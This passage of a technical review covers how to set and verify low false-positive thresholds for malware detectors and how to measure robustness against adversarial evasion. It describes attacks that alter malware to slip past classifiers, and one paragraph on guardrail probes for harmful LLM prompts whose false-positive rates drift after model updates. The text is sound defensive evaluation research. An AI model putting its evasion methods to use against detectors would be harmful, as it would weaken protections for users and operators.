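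Choosing the lowest threshold whose FPR on the available data is within the limit does not reliably keep the true FPR within it. Tong and colleagues tested this simple approach on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, because the chosen threshold is as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high. Cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and averages the FPR over them, did no better.

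Their method trains the model on some of the benign files and all of the malicious ones, then sorts the scores of the remaining n benign files from lowest to highest. If the kth score is the threshold, n − k of these files lie above it. The probability that the true FPR exceeds a is at most the probability of getting n − k or fewer false positives if each of the n files had probability a of being one. The method picks the lowest threshold for which this probability is no more than d. It works with any model that produces scores, however well it ranks files. The table shows how many benign validation files may score above the threshold for a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence.

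| Benign validation files | Allowed above the threshold by the obvious approach | Allowed above the threshold with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 947 |

To be reasonably sure of staying below a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an operator with 10,000 files has to aim for 0.04%, while an operator with a million can aim for just under 0.1%.

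Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, aiming for 0.9 times each target false-positive rate. With a million benign validation files and a target of 0.1%, this allows 900 false positives, which is below the limit of 947 for 95% confidence that the true rate meets the target. The margin is too small for a target of 0.001%. Even if all 2.5 million validation files in SOREL-20M were benign, the target would allow 25 false positives and the safeguard 22, but 95% confidence requires no more than 16.

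The method is now standard in statistics, but mostly for much looser limits. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version with a default limit of 10%. Tong and colleagues thought their minimum sample sizes were easy to meet in most applications, and for a limit of 5% the minimum is only 59 items. A malware detector needs about 50 times as many for a limit of 0.1%, and about 5,000 times as many for 0.001%.

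### Measuring the realised rate

A guarantee that the FPR is below a limit doesn't say what the FPR is. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for measuring it. If a detector has a true FPR of p, a test on n benign files produces np false positives on average, and the count varies with a standard deviation of about √(np). The 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way, so its relative half-width r is 2 / √(np). Solving for n gives:

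n = 4 / (r² × p)

For a margin of ±50%, this is 16/p, the rule of thumb that Cisco gives its customers. Nguyen and colleagues say a test should be large enough that the expected number of false positives is at least 100. By Berlin's formula, an expected count of 100 gives a margin of ±20%. The table compares these requirements.

| FPR | Minimum for a 95% guarantee | Measured to ±50% | Measured to ±20% | Measured to ±10% |
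|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 160,000 | 1 million | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1.6 million | 10 million | 40 million |

An evaluation needs two sets of this many benign files, one to choose the threshold and one to test it. Malicious files don't count towards either total.

Small tests can easily make a detector look safer than it is. In *Increasing the effectiveness of threat detection*, Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova (2026) trained malware detectors on files from one source and tested them on files from another, with a target FPR of 1%. They had only 119 benign test files, so one false positive gives an FPR of 0.84% and two give 1.68%. One detector had no false positives, but the 95% interval for its FPR reaches 3.05%, three times the target. They report that interval and warn that zero observed false positives doesn't mean zero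 risk. They chose each threshold by counting false positives on training files, scored by a model that hadn't been trained on them, and allowed eight in one experiment and two in the other. However, they describe the final detectors in their table as those with at most one false positive on the test, so the test files may also have influenced the choice.

The formula for the minimum number of files also applies to a test with no false positives. If a detector raises no false alarms on 2,995 independent benign files, its FPR is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Emsisoft raised no false alarms on Virus Bulletin's 100,000 clean files, which is compatible with an FPR of up to about 0.003% if those files are a fair sample of what customers have.

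### How firm the 80.2% result is

On SOREL-20M, the detector had a TPR of 80.2% at a target FPR of 0.001%, or 10 in a million. The realised FPR was 4.2 in a million, based on only 12 false positives among 2,834,441 benign files. An exact 95% interval for 12 cases runs from about 2 to 7 in a million, so on this calculation the detector met the target.

The test is nevertheless too small by the researchers' own standard of at least 100 expected false positives. At the target rate it should produce only 28, or 42 if the malicious files are counted as well. Meeting the standard would take 10 million benign files. At the looser target of 0.01%, the same test set should produce 283 false positives, so the TPR of 90.2% is much better supported.

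The uncertainty is mostly in the FPR. With 1.36 million malicious test files, chance affects the TPR at this threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points. A different set of validation files would have led to a different threshold but probably a similar TPR, because the TPR rises by only ten percentage points between the two strictest targets while the realised FPR rises 21-fold. The abstract gives 80% as the TPR at a realised FPR of 0.001%, but in the detailed results 0.001% is the target. The realised FPR was less than half of that target, so a threshold with a realised FPR of exactly 0.001% would have caught slightly more malware.

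### Near-duplicate files

The intervals and guarantees so far assume that the files are independent, but benign files often aren't. Successive versions of a program share most of their code, and installers built with the same tool look alike. If a detector flags one file, it will probably flag others like it. The 58 harmless documents that Raff, Filar and Holt collected came mostly from two financial tools, so they were closer to a handful of independent mistakes than to 58.

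Near-duplicate files make the usual confidence interval too narrow, because they add to the file count without adding as much information. Suppose, for example, that the benign files in SOREL-20M came in groups of four near-identical files, and that the detector always gave all four the same verdict. The 12 false positives would then be three independent events among about 709,000 groups. The estimate would still be 4.2 in a million, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.9 to 12 in a million, and the test would no longer show that the detector had met its target. Near-duplicates could also explain part of the trees' overshoot at 0.1%, if a few large groups in the test set happened to score above the threshold. Tong and colleagues' method also requires independence, so near-duplicates weaken its guarantee too.

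Nobody seems to have published the number of near-duplicates among the benign files of SOREL-20M, but figures for other security datasets are high. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined collections of malware converted into images. In one, MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images had an exact or near-duplicate in the training set. Removing files with identical fingerprints doesn't remove every duplicate. Another collection had no repeated fingerprints, yet 15.6% of its images were duplicates.

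Joyce and colleagues took more care with EMBER2024. They compared files with a similarity measure called TLSH and discarded any file that was too close to one already selected from the same week. The filter doesn't compare files from different weeks, so it can keep several versions of a program that its developer updates every month. Filtering also changes what the test measures, because customers do receive many versions of the same program and a false alarm on each is a separate nuisance. An evaluation can keep the near-duplicates and still give a valid interval if it treats each group of related files as one unit when calculating the uncertainty.

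### Keeping the rate stable between releases

A vendor has to choose a new threshold whenever it retrains the model, because the same score may correspond to a different FPR. Security vendors retrain often because attackers constantly change their methods. A threshold of 0.9 might give an FPR of 0.1% in one release and 0.5% in the next, even if the new model is better at telling malicious files from benign ones. Customers who block everything above 0.9 would then get five times as many false alarms.

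Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a similar effect in detectors of harmful prompts to language models. Each detector is a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activity. Shire and Kim set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 1%, then replaced the language model with an updated one, leaving the detector and threshold unchanged. In 10 of 18 comparisons the realised FPR at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest change was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

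The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the cases where the false-positive rate (FPR) had doubled or halved. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more benign items end up above the threshold. A developer who checked only the AUC would have approved these updates. Shire and Kim scored stored benign prompts with the updated system and chose a new threshold from those scores, which returned the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without any new labels.

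An open-source tool that Cisco released in 2026 does this for the whole range of thresholds, because some customers block files automatically while others only add a note to a log. For each release, the tool scores a large set of benign items with the new model, sorts them by score, and calculates the FPR at each score. It then converts the scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1%, 0.7 means 0.01% and 0.85 means 0.001%. A customer who blocks everything above 0.5 can keep that setting after an update. The tool uses no malicious examples, because the FPR doesn't depend on them and past attacks don't predict future ones well.

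Berlin, who developed the method, tested it on a public set of credit card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones for calibration and 139,315 others for the test. At a target of 0.1%, the realised FPR was 0.1005%. At 0.01%, 13 transactions exceeded the threshold, for a realised FPR of 0.0093% with a 95% interval from 0.005% to 0.016%. These rates are close to their targets, but the test was easy because it used a single detector and a random division of one dataset. It checks the conversion from scores to rates, but not whether the rate holds when the detector is actually retrained or when what customers receive changes.

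The tool can't make up for too little benign data. Below the lowest FPR that the calibration set supports, it extends the curve in a straight line, and Berlin advises collecting more benign items before relying on that part of the scale. He also corrects a small bias in converting ranks to rates. At a target of 0.1% with 50,000 benign items, the correction is about 0.6% of the rate, while the sampling error is about 28%.

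Tied scores set another limit, because no threshold can separate items with the same score. Berlin gives an example in which 24 benign items share the highest score, so the FPR jumps from zero to 0.04%. His results table nevertheless lists a rate of 0.01% on a calibration set of the same size. Boosted trees are prone to ties, and on the credit card data their scores stopped distinguishing between items at an FPR of around 0.1%.

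Recalibration also assumes that the stored benign files still resemble the ones customers receive. If customers start using new kinds of software, the realised FPR can move away from the target even with the same model and threshold.

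## What it means to be robust at a fixed false-positive rate

A detector can meet its target false-positive rate and still miss most of the malware that attackers alter to evade it. To measure robustness, a tester therefore has to attack the detector with its threshold frozen.

### The definition

A tester measures the robust TPR at an FPR of a in three steps:

1. Choose the threshold t that gives an FPR of a on benign files, and freeze it.
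2. Let the attacker alter each malicious test file within stated limits, trying to bring its score down to t or below.
3. Count the malicious files that the detector still flags, and divide by the number of all malicious test files, including those it missed before the attack.

Let L(x) be the set of all working versions of a file x that the attacker could make within the limits, including x itself. Then:

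robust TPR = share of malicious files x for which the lowest score in L(x) is above t

Testers can't score every file in L(x), so they run a particular attack and use the lowest score it finds. A better attack might find a lower score, so the measured figure is only an upper limit on the true robust TPR, which can be much lower. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) ran seven attacks on PAD-SMA, a hardened detector of Android malware, with no cap on the number of changes. The weakest attack had a success rate of 36.82%, and the strongest, which they had designed, had a success rate of 94.56%. In earlier tests with 15 attacks, the success rate was below 16.55%.

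The limits also cover what the attacker knows, so a robust TPR means little without a description of the attacker. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the detector that won the main robustness track of a 2025 competition for robust Android malware detectors, organised by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues. The detector flagged 78.3% of unaltered malware at an FPR of 0.98%. The paper also reports results against two attackers, each allowed to change 100 features, such as the permissions an app requests. One attacker knew the features, saw the scores and edited the feature values directly, which reduced the TPR to 19.9%. The other edited real apps without knowing the model or its features, and the TPR fell only to 77.7%.

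### Attack success rate and its denominator

The attack success rate (ASR) leaves out the files that the detector missed from the start. Suppose a detector flags D of M malicious files, the attacker alters all D of them, and E evade detection. Then:

robust TPR = (D − E) / M = (D / M) × (1 − E / D) = clean TPR × (1 − ASR)

The clean TPR is the TPR on unaltered files. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical detectors that run at the same FPR and are tested on the same 2,000 malicious files.

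| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 1,900 (95%) | 1,100 (55%) |
| Evade after alteration | 380 | 55 |
| ASR | 20% | 5% |
| Still flagged | 1,520 | 1,045 |
| Robust TPR | 76% | 52% |

By ASR, B is the better detector, yet A still flags 475 more malicious files after the attack.

The two ASRs have different denominators because detectors with the same FPR can flag different malware. Suppose A flags all 1,100 malicious files that B flags, and the same 55 of them evade both detectors when attacked. A also flags 800 files that B misses, and 325 of those evade A when attacked. A does at least as well as B on every file, but its ASR is four times as high (20% versus 5%). Something like this could easily happen in practice, since the extra files that a better detector catches may score only just above its threshold. Some testers avoid the problem by attacking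 only malware that all the compared detectors flag.

Published papers calculate evasion rates with different denominators. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) attacks only malware that the detector had classified correctly. *Android HIV* (2018) divides by all malware in the test set, including any the detector had already missed. Under the second definition, A's evasion rate is 24% and B's is 48%, so the ranking reverses. *Android HIV* reports evasion rates against Drebin, a well-known Android detector, of 99% for its best-informed attacker and 60% for its least informed. Both rates include any files that Drebin would have missed without an attack, so subtracting either rate from 100% gives the robust TPR.

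Failed attacks cause another discrepancy. *Intriguing Properties* reports a success rate of 100%, but only for apps that the attack produced, excluding those that crashed the analysis software. An app that the attacker can't alter stays flagged. If the software failed on 10% of detected apps, the true ASR would be 90%, and a detector with a clean TPR of 80% would have a robust TPR of 8% instead of zero.

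The formula also assumes that the attacker leaves missed files alone. *Easy to Fool?* (2019), a study of scanners for malicious PDF files, points out that an alteration can backfire and make a scanner flag a file it would otherwise have passed. If r is the share of missed files that become detectable in this way, the full formula is:

robust TPR = clean TPR × (1 − ASR) + (1 − clean TPR) × r

If r is 10%, a tester who altered every file would report a robust TPR of 57% for detector B. A sensible attacker would send the 900 missed files unchanged, which would bring B's robust TPR back down to 52%.

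The simplest remedy is to publish the counts. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), which tested antivirus products and machine-learning models, separately counts files missed before any change, files that evaded detection once modified, and files still detected after ten modifications. Readers can calculate any of the rates above from those three numbers.

### Accuracy, certificates and curves

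Robust accuracy is the share of all files, malicious and benign, that a detector classifies correctly when the malicious files have been attacked. Like ordinary accuracy, it depends on the ratio of malicious to benign files. At an FPR of 1%, detector A would miss 24% of the attacked malware, but its robust accuracy would be 87.5% on a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign files and 98.8% on one with 99 benign files for every malicious one. Some papers use "accuracy" for the attacked malware alone. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, for example, treat an accuracy of 83.45% as equivalent to an ASR of 16.55%. Accuracy in this sense is the same as robust TPR if the ASR is calculated over all the malware.

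Certified accuracy is the share of files that a defence provably classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Computed on malicious files only, it gives a lower limit on the robust TPR, while testing against an attack gives an upper limit. If a proof covers 40% of the malware and the best known attack leaves 70% flagged, the true robust TPR is between 40% and 70%. This range is valid only if both figures use the same threshold and the same limits on the attacker, and it doesn't cover changes outside those limits.

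A single robust TPR applies to one strength of attack, so many papers plot a curve instead. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) plots one for Android detectors at a fixed FPR of 0.5%. The attacker added between zero and 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps, and the curve shows the share classified as benign. One minus that share is the robust TPR, or the clean TPR when no features are added.

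One detector can have a higher robust TPR than another when the attacker makes few changes, but a lower one when the attacker makes many. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested SAdvNet, an adversarially trained network that forms part of their winning detector, on its own. With 25 changes, SAdvNet had a robust TPR of 47.0%, compared with 43.3% for the full detector, but with 100 changes it had 12.4%, compared with 19.9%. SAdvNet's FPR was 1.70%, above the competition's 1% limit, so its lead at 25 changes may come from a looser operating point.

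### Why the threshold changes the result

Raising the threshold also lowers the robust TPR, because an attacker doesn't have to lower a file's score as much to evade detection. Suppose an attack can lower any score by d. At threshold t, a file stays flagged only if its original score was above t + d, so the robust TPR at t equals the clean TPR at t + d.

In a hypothetical test, a detector scores 90 of 100 malicious files at 0.98, five at 0.85 and five at 0.30, and an attack lowers each score by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the same 95 files before and after the attack. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags 95 before the attack but none after it. The clean TPR is 95% at both thresholds, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

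*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a similar contrast in detectors of malicious PDF files. One detector's developers had found that moving its threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 hardly affected accuracy, because most files scored close to 0 or 1. In the paper's own experiments, however, even a slight change in the threshold could make evasion much easier or harder. The paper suggests lowering the threshold so that fewer files pass as benign, but an operator with a strict FPR limit may be unable to do this. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that attackers can exploit the gap left by a conservatively high threshold.

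Testers also can't reuse one set of altered files at every threshold. Many attacks stop changing a file as soon as it evades detection, to keep the changes few, so a file altered to evade a threshold of 0.871 may score 0.86. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.5 and rescores that file, it counts as detected, although a few more changes might have brought its score below 0.5. If the tester raises the threshold instead, the earlier successes still evade, but the attack may have abandoned other files that could evade the new threshold.

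The tester has to rerun the attack at each operating point. One exception is an attack that keeps lowering the score until it has used up its allowed changes. For such an attack, the tester can store the lowest score for each file and calculate the robust TPR at any threshold. An attack that receives only verdicts always needs a rerun, because the verdicts that guide it depend on the threshold.

### Detectors that are hard to compare

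A detector that flags every file has an ASR of 0% but an FPR of 100%, so the definition excludes it at any useful operating point. Less extreme versions can still look good when a paper emphasises other measures. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) studied defences that monitor the sequence of files submitted to a detector and can return "malicious" when the sequence looks like an attack. In their most hostile test condition, 90% of submissions were altered malware, and the rest were half benign files and half unaltered malware. A defence that called everything malicious would have had an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 0.97. One defence they tested, PRADA, scored fairly well on both measures in some cases, but it had a high FPR on nearly every dataset, and Rashid and Such concluded that it was probably classifying most submissions as malware.

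The FPR can also change during an attack if the defence pools submissions from different users. Rashid and Such's MalProtect pools those of all users, so a benign file might look suspicious because of what somebody else has just submitted. An FPR measured in a quiet period isn't enough, and Rashid and Such measured it at several levels of attack.

A subtler problem with comparing detectors at the default threshold of 0.5 is that their FPRs can differ. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues combined an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one in two ways, and lifted the competition's FPR limit for this experiment. The robust TPR at 25 changes was 21.3% when they averaged the two scores and 40.1% when they applied the networks in sequence. But the FPR was also higher in sequence, at 1.66% compared with 0.52% for averaging.

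The difference in FPR follows from the design. The rules of the sequence amount to flagging an app whenever either network gives it at least 0.5, so the sequence raises every alarm that either network would raise alone. Averaging lets a low score cancel a high one. With a threshold low enough to give an FPR of 1.66%, the averaged detector would also have kept more malware, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap would remain. (The results for another sequence in the same experiment show a lower FPR than one of its own networks, which these rules don't allow.)

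Some detectors can decline to classify an app. PAD-SMA has a second model that checks for signs of tampering, and the system can set aside an app that the main model labels benign but the second labels suspicious. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested it against an attacker who didn't know about the second model, it set aside 96.68% of the altered apps. The ASR was 100% if they excluded those apps and 3.32% if they counted them as flagged.

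Counting rejected apps as flagged is reasonable, because someone must block or examine them, but the same rule must then apply to benign apps. Applying it raised PAD-SMA's FPR from 7.86% to 10.43%. For ICNN, another detector with a second model, the FPR rose from 3.24% to 10.63%. A paper that paired the lower FPR with the lower ASR would report a combination that the detector doesn't achieve. The rejection rate alone can also exceed an operator's limit. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set the second model's threshold to exclude the most suspicious 5% of validation apps, which is far above an FPR of 0.1%.

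A detector that takes a majority vote of several models, as some in EXE-Bench do, has no final score to compare with a threshold. The number of votes can serve as a rough score, but five models give only five settings, from one vote to five. Rashid and Such tested a majority rule and a veto rule, under which one vote is enough to flag a file. Against an attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts, the veto rule held evasion to about 50% at most, while the average over all the detectors without a sequence-watching defence was above 70%. But a veto rule raises every false alarm that any member raises, so this advantage needs checking at an equal FPR. If no number of votes gives the target FPR, a tester can adjust the thresholds of the individual models, or measure the voting detector's FPR and set the other detectors' thresholds to match.

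### What published results allow a reader to check

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's study is among the more thorough recent evaluations of Android defences. They randomly divided 23,196 apps, about half of them malicious, into training, validation and test sets, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector. They report the attack success rate (ASR), false-positive rate (FPR), F1 and share of excluded apps. The table shows results for five of their detectors under an attack that could change up to ten features. It counts suspicious apps as flagged. The last column is calculated from their figures.

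| Detector | FPR | Clean TPR | ASR | Robust TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.13% | 97.87% | 94.75% | about 5% |
| Adversarial training with one attack (AT-rFGSM) | 6.45% | 98.87% | 51.35% | about 48% |
| Adversarial training with several attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 9.61% | 99.23% | 23.32% | about 76% |
| Second model only (ICNN) | 10.63% | 98.00% | 94.75% | about 5% |
| Second model and adversarial training (PAD-SMA) | 10.43% | 99.19% | 36.34% | about 63% |

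The denominator of the ASR is uncertain. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write that they attacked all 3,104 malicious test apps, but a fifth of the dataset's 11,583 malicious apps is only about 2,317. They also don't state whether the ASR includes apps missed before the attack. Whether it includes them hardly matters here, because the detectors miss so little unaltered malware. The robust TPR of AT-MaxMA is either 76.7% or 76.1%, depending on the interpretation.

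The FPRs are a much bigger obstacle. AT-MaxMA flags three times as many benign apps as the ordinary network, which may explain some of its robustness. It can't explain all of it, since ICNN has the highest FPR in the table and almost no robustness. But readers can't tell how the detectors would rank at an equal FPR, and the test set is too small to measure a strict one. It has about 2,300 benign apps, so an FPR of 0.1% would mean about two false positives.

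Because this test is balanced, AT-MaxMA has an F1 of 95.12% even though it flags almost one in ten benign apps. With 80 benign apps for every malicious one, the same TPR and FPR would give an F1 of about 21%.

The Android competition's results come closer to the definition. Its main track admitted only detectors with an FPR of at most 1% on 5,000 benign apps and ranked them by how many of 1,250 malicious apps they still flagged after 100 feature changes. The winner flagged 249 and the runner-up 68. Readers can compute both measures, since dividing these detection rates by the clean TPRs and subtracting from 1 gives ASRs of 75% and 93%.

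The 1% rule caps the false-positive rate but doesn't put the detectors at the same operating point. The winner had 49 false positives and the runner-up 22, so the runner-up could have used a lower threshold and still qualified. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues put the winner's advantage at 266%. An advantage that large probably wouldn't disappear at an equal FPR, but its size there is unknown. The winner's 49 false positives also don't establish that its true FPR is below 1%, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

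A recent review asks for a stricter limit. Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026), in *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, propose a protocol with five parts:

- a temporal split;
- ROC results at an FPR of 0.1% or below;
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR;
- separate results on evasive or packed malware where a dataset provides it (packed programs are compressed or encrypted to hide their contents);
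- a checklist for deployment, including speed, updates and an acceptable number of false positives.

The limit of 0.1% would rule out every operating point in the table above. But this part of the protocol doesn't ensure that testers fix the threshold in advance, because they can read a point off the ROC curve after scoring the test files. Testing on evasive malware also doesn't replace testing against an attack. EMBER2024, the dataset that Huynh and colleagues use as their example, includes malware that antivirus products initially missed. Nobody altered those files to evade the detector under test, and the dataset has no before-and-after pairs, so a reader can calculate the TPR on difficult files but not the ASR or the robust TPR.

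Their example also does not meet their own limit, because the baseline result they quote, a TPR of about 94%, is at an FPR of 1%. They conclude that EMBER2024 satisfies all five parts "out of the box", but they also say the user has to supply the deployment checklist.

### The minimum a paper must state

To check a claim of robustness at a fixed FPR, a reader needs the following:

- the target FPR, the files used to choose the threshold, and the realised FPR with the number of benign test files behind it;
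- the clean TPR at that threshold;
- what the attacker could change and by how much, what the attacker knew, how many times they could query the detector, and whether the altered files still worked;
- the number of malicious files in the test, with separate counts of those missed before the attack, those that evaded, those that the attack could not alter, and those still flagged;
- how the paper counted deferred or rejected files, with the same rule for malicious and benign ones;
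- confirmation that the attack ran against the complete detector at the stated threshold, and was rerun for every other threshold reported.

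## What hardening a detector costs at a fixed false-positive rate

Hardening can make a detector miss more unaltered malware. To measure this tradeoff, a tester has to run the original and hardened detectors at the same FPR, then compare the rise in robust TPR with the fall in clean TPR. There is a simple argument that the fall should be largest at the very low FPRs that operators need.

### The argument, with an invented example

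Attackers evade detectors by making malware look more like benign files. A detector hardened against them flags malware that looks partly benign, so it will probably also give higher scores to some benign files that look partly malicious. At a low FPR, the few benign files with the highest scores determine the threshold. If hardening raises the scores of even a small group of benign files, the threshold has to rise too, and the detector then misses unaltered malware that it used to catch.

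The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the scores of benign files follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of malicious files a normal distribution with mean 5 and the same spread. Hardening moves 1% of the benign files to a distribution with mean 3 and changes nothing else. The new threshold t for a given FPR then solves this equation, in which Z is a standard normal variable:

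0.99 × P(Z > t) + 0.01 × P(Z > t − 3) = FPR

The TPR is P(Z > t − 5). This gives the following results.

| Measure | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9998 | 0.9990 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 97% | 76% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.01% | 90% | 37% |

The AUC and the TPR at a 1% FPR hardly change. At a 0.1% FPR, the threshold rises from 3.09 to 4.29 and the detector misses almost a quarter of the malware. About 99% of its false alarms now come from the 1% of benign files whose scores went up.

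If an operator kept the old threshold of 3.09, the TPR would stay at 97%, but the FPR would rise from 0.1% to 0.56%. Comparing detectors at unequal FPRs can therefore hide the entire drop in TPR that hardening causes at a fixed FPR.

Hardening can reduce the robust TPR. Suppose an attack lowers every malicious score by 2 before hardening but only by 1 afterwards. The robust TPR then rises from 75% to 91% at an FPR of 1%, but falls from 46% to 39% at an FPR of 0.1%, where hardening raises the threshold by more than the 1 point it removes from the attack's effect.

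These results depend heavily on how far the benign scores move. If the same 1% of benign files moved only to a mean of 1, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be 96.9%, almost the same as before. The argument shows how hardening could greatly reduce the TPR at a fixed FPR, but measurements are needed to determine whether it does.

There is some direct evidence that hardening raises the scores a detector gives benign samples. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, adversarial training with several attacks tripled an Android detector's FPR, but without a comparison at an equal FPR, this doesn't show how much the hardening reduced detection.

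### Adversarial training on raw bytes

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, measured the price at an FPR of 0.1%. They started with a MalConv network already trained on VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows programs first seen in 2020, about half of them malicious. They then hardened copies of the network against three attacks that keep a program working:

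- Instruction replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones. For example, it can replace an instruction that adds 24 with one that subtracts −24.
- Displacement moves blocks of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, chosen to lower the score.
- Appending adds a section at the end of the file and fills it with bytes chosen to lower the score.

Displacement and appending also had a budget, which let the file grow by 1%, 3% or 5%.

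Each training batch contained four ordinary files and four that an attack had just altered to fool the current version of the network. Generating the altered files was the main obstacle. With the original replacement attack, one pass over the training data would have taken about 31 years of computation. The researchers made the attacks faster, stopped them after at most ten rounds and ran more than 140 at a time, which cut a pass to between one and ten days.

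The attacker knew everything about the network and had up to 200 rounds per file. The researchers attacked 100 malicious files that the original network had detected with high confidence, and repeated each attack five times. They set each network's threshold at the score that 0.1% of the 13,926 benign test files exceeded, so about 14 files determined each threshold. Because they chose the thresholds using the test set, this is the invalid procedure that Nguyen and colleagues criticised.

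The table shows the results after one full pass over the training data. The attack success rates (ASRs) for displacement and appending are averages over the three budgets. Each row for training on replacement or displacement is an average over four networks.

| Altered files used in training | Clean TPR at FPR 0.1% | ASR of displacement | ASR of replacement | ASR of appending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
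| None | 96.1% | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Replacement | 95.4% | 81% | 10% | 83% |
| Displacement | 94.8% | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| All three attacks | 91.2% | 14% | 13% | 21% |
| Appending, 1% budget | 90.1% | 66% | 16% | 30% |

Training on all three attacks gave the broadest protection. An attacker who used the most effective of the three succeeded 90% of the time against the original network but only 21% against the hardened one. However, the share of unaltered malware that the network missed more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.8%. The robust TPR, estimated as the clean TPR multiplied by 1 minus the highest ASR, rose from roughly 10% to roughly 72%. These estimates are rough because the 100 attacked files were easy for the original network to detect.

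The loss in clean TPR varied with the attack used in training. Training on replacement or displacement reduced it by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance when 14 files set the threshold. Training on appended bytes reduced it by six points. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the loss grows when the altered files differ more from ordinary programs. They saw this with a faster method called greedy training, which overwrites a program's most influential bytes without keeping the program functional. Greedy training cut the clean TPR to 86% and left the network easier to evade than training on all three attacks did.

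Training on appended bytes with all three budgets caused the largest loss. The clean TPR fell from 96% to 17%, and the ASR rose to 94% for each of the three attacks. Such different attacks are unlikely to have the same success rate by coincidence. More likely, most of the malware already scored below the new threshold, so the attacker had little left to do. Lucas and colleagues also attribute the result to the threshold, which the altered files could get under more easily after this training.

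Hardening may have caused this collapse by raising benign scores, as in the invented example, or by lowering the scores of malicious files. Either change reduces the clean TPR at a fixed FPR, and the published results don't separate the two. Plots of benign and malicious scores before and after hardening would show which scores changed.

Part of the drop in TPR was temporary. Networks trained on displacement had a mean TPR of 89.8% after 10,000 batches, 93.7% after 25,000 and 94.8% after 55,000. They gained most of their robustness in the first 10,000 batches, when the average ASR of displacement fell from 90% to 21%. The network trained on all three attacks followed the same pattern. Its TPR rose from 83.8% to 91.2% and was still rising when training stopped. A study that stops training early to save computation will therefore overstate the drop in TPR.

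VTFeed may also understate how much detection is lost by hardening at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). The dataset labels a file malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flag it and benign if none does, and it leaves out everything in between. Benign files that one or two products wrongly flag could push up the threshold at a low FPR. Customers have such files, but the 13,926 files that set the threshold here include none.

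### Hardening with almost no loss

A later experiment on the same dataset is the best evidence against an inevitable cost. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, improved greedy training and called the result GreedyBlock. They made four main changes:

1. They put the altered bytes in one to five continuous blocks, because displacement and appending also insert bytes in blocks.
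2. They added dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's inputs to zero during training so that the network can't rely on a few bytes.
3. They altered one file in each batch, where greedy training had altered half of them.
4. They tried smaller budgets and up to three passes over the training data.

Altering fewer files, and less of each one, keeps the training data closer to ordinary programs. If the argument about benign scores is right, this should reduce how much detection is lost to hardening at a fixed false-positive rate.

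The researchers trained and attacked 375 networks, each with a different combination of settings. The table compares the most robust of these with the original network and the most robust earlier one. For each network, it gives the highest ASR across seven attacks: replacement, plus displacement and appending with each of the three budgets.

| Network | Clean TPR at FPR 0.1% | Highest ASR | Computing time for training |
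|---|---|---|---|
| Original MalConv | 96% | 99% | not given |
| Trained on all three attacks | 91% | 33% | about 173 days |
| Best GreedyBlock network | 96% | 17% | about 11 days |

The best GreedyBlock network was more robust than any earlier one and detected as much unaltered malware as the original, to the nearest percentage point. If the ASR of 17% held for all the malware it detects, its robust TPR would be about 80%. Hardening evidently doesn't have to lower the detection rate by several percentage points at an FPR of 0.1%, at least against these attacks on this dataset.

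The ASR is probably somewhat too low. The researchers used the same attacks on the same 100 files to choose the winner and to measure its robustness, so some of its lead may be luck. Even without this selection, 17 successes in 100 files give a 95% interval from about 10% to 26%. The rate also covers only one attack at a time. An attacker who tried all seven on each file would succeed at least as often as with the best one.

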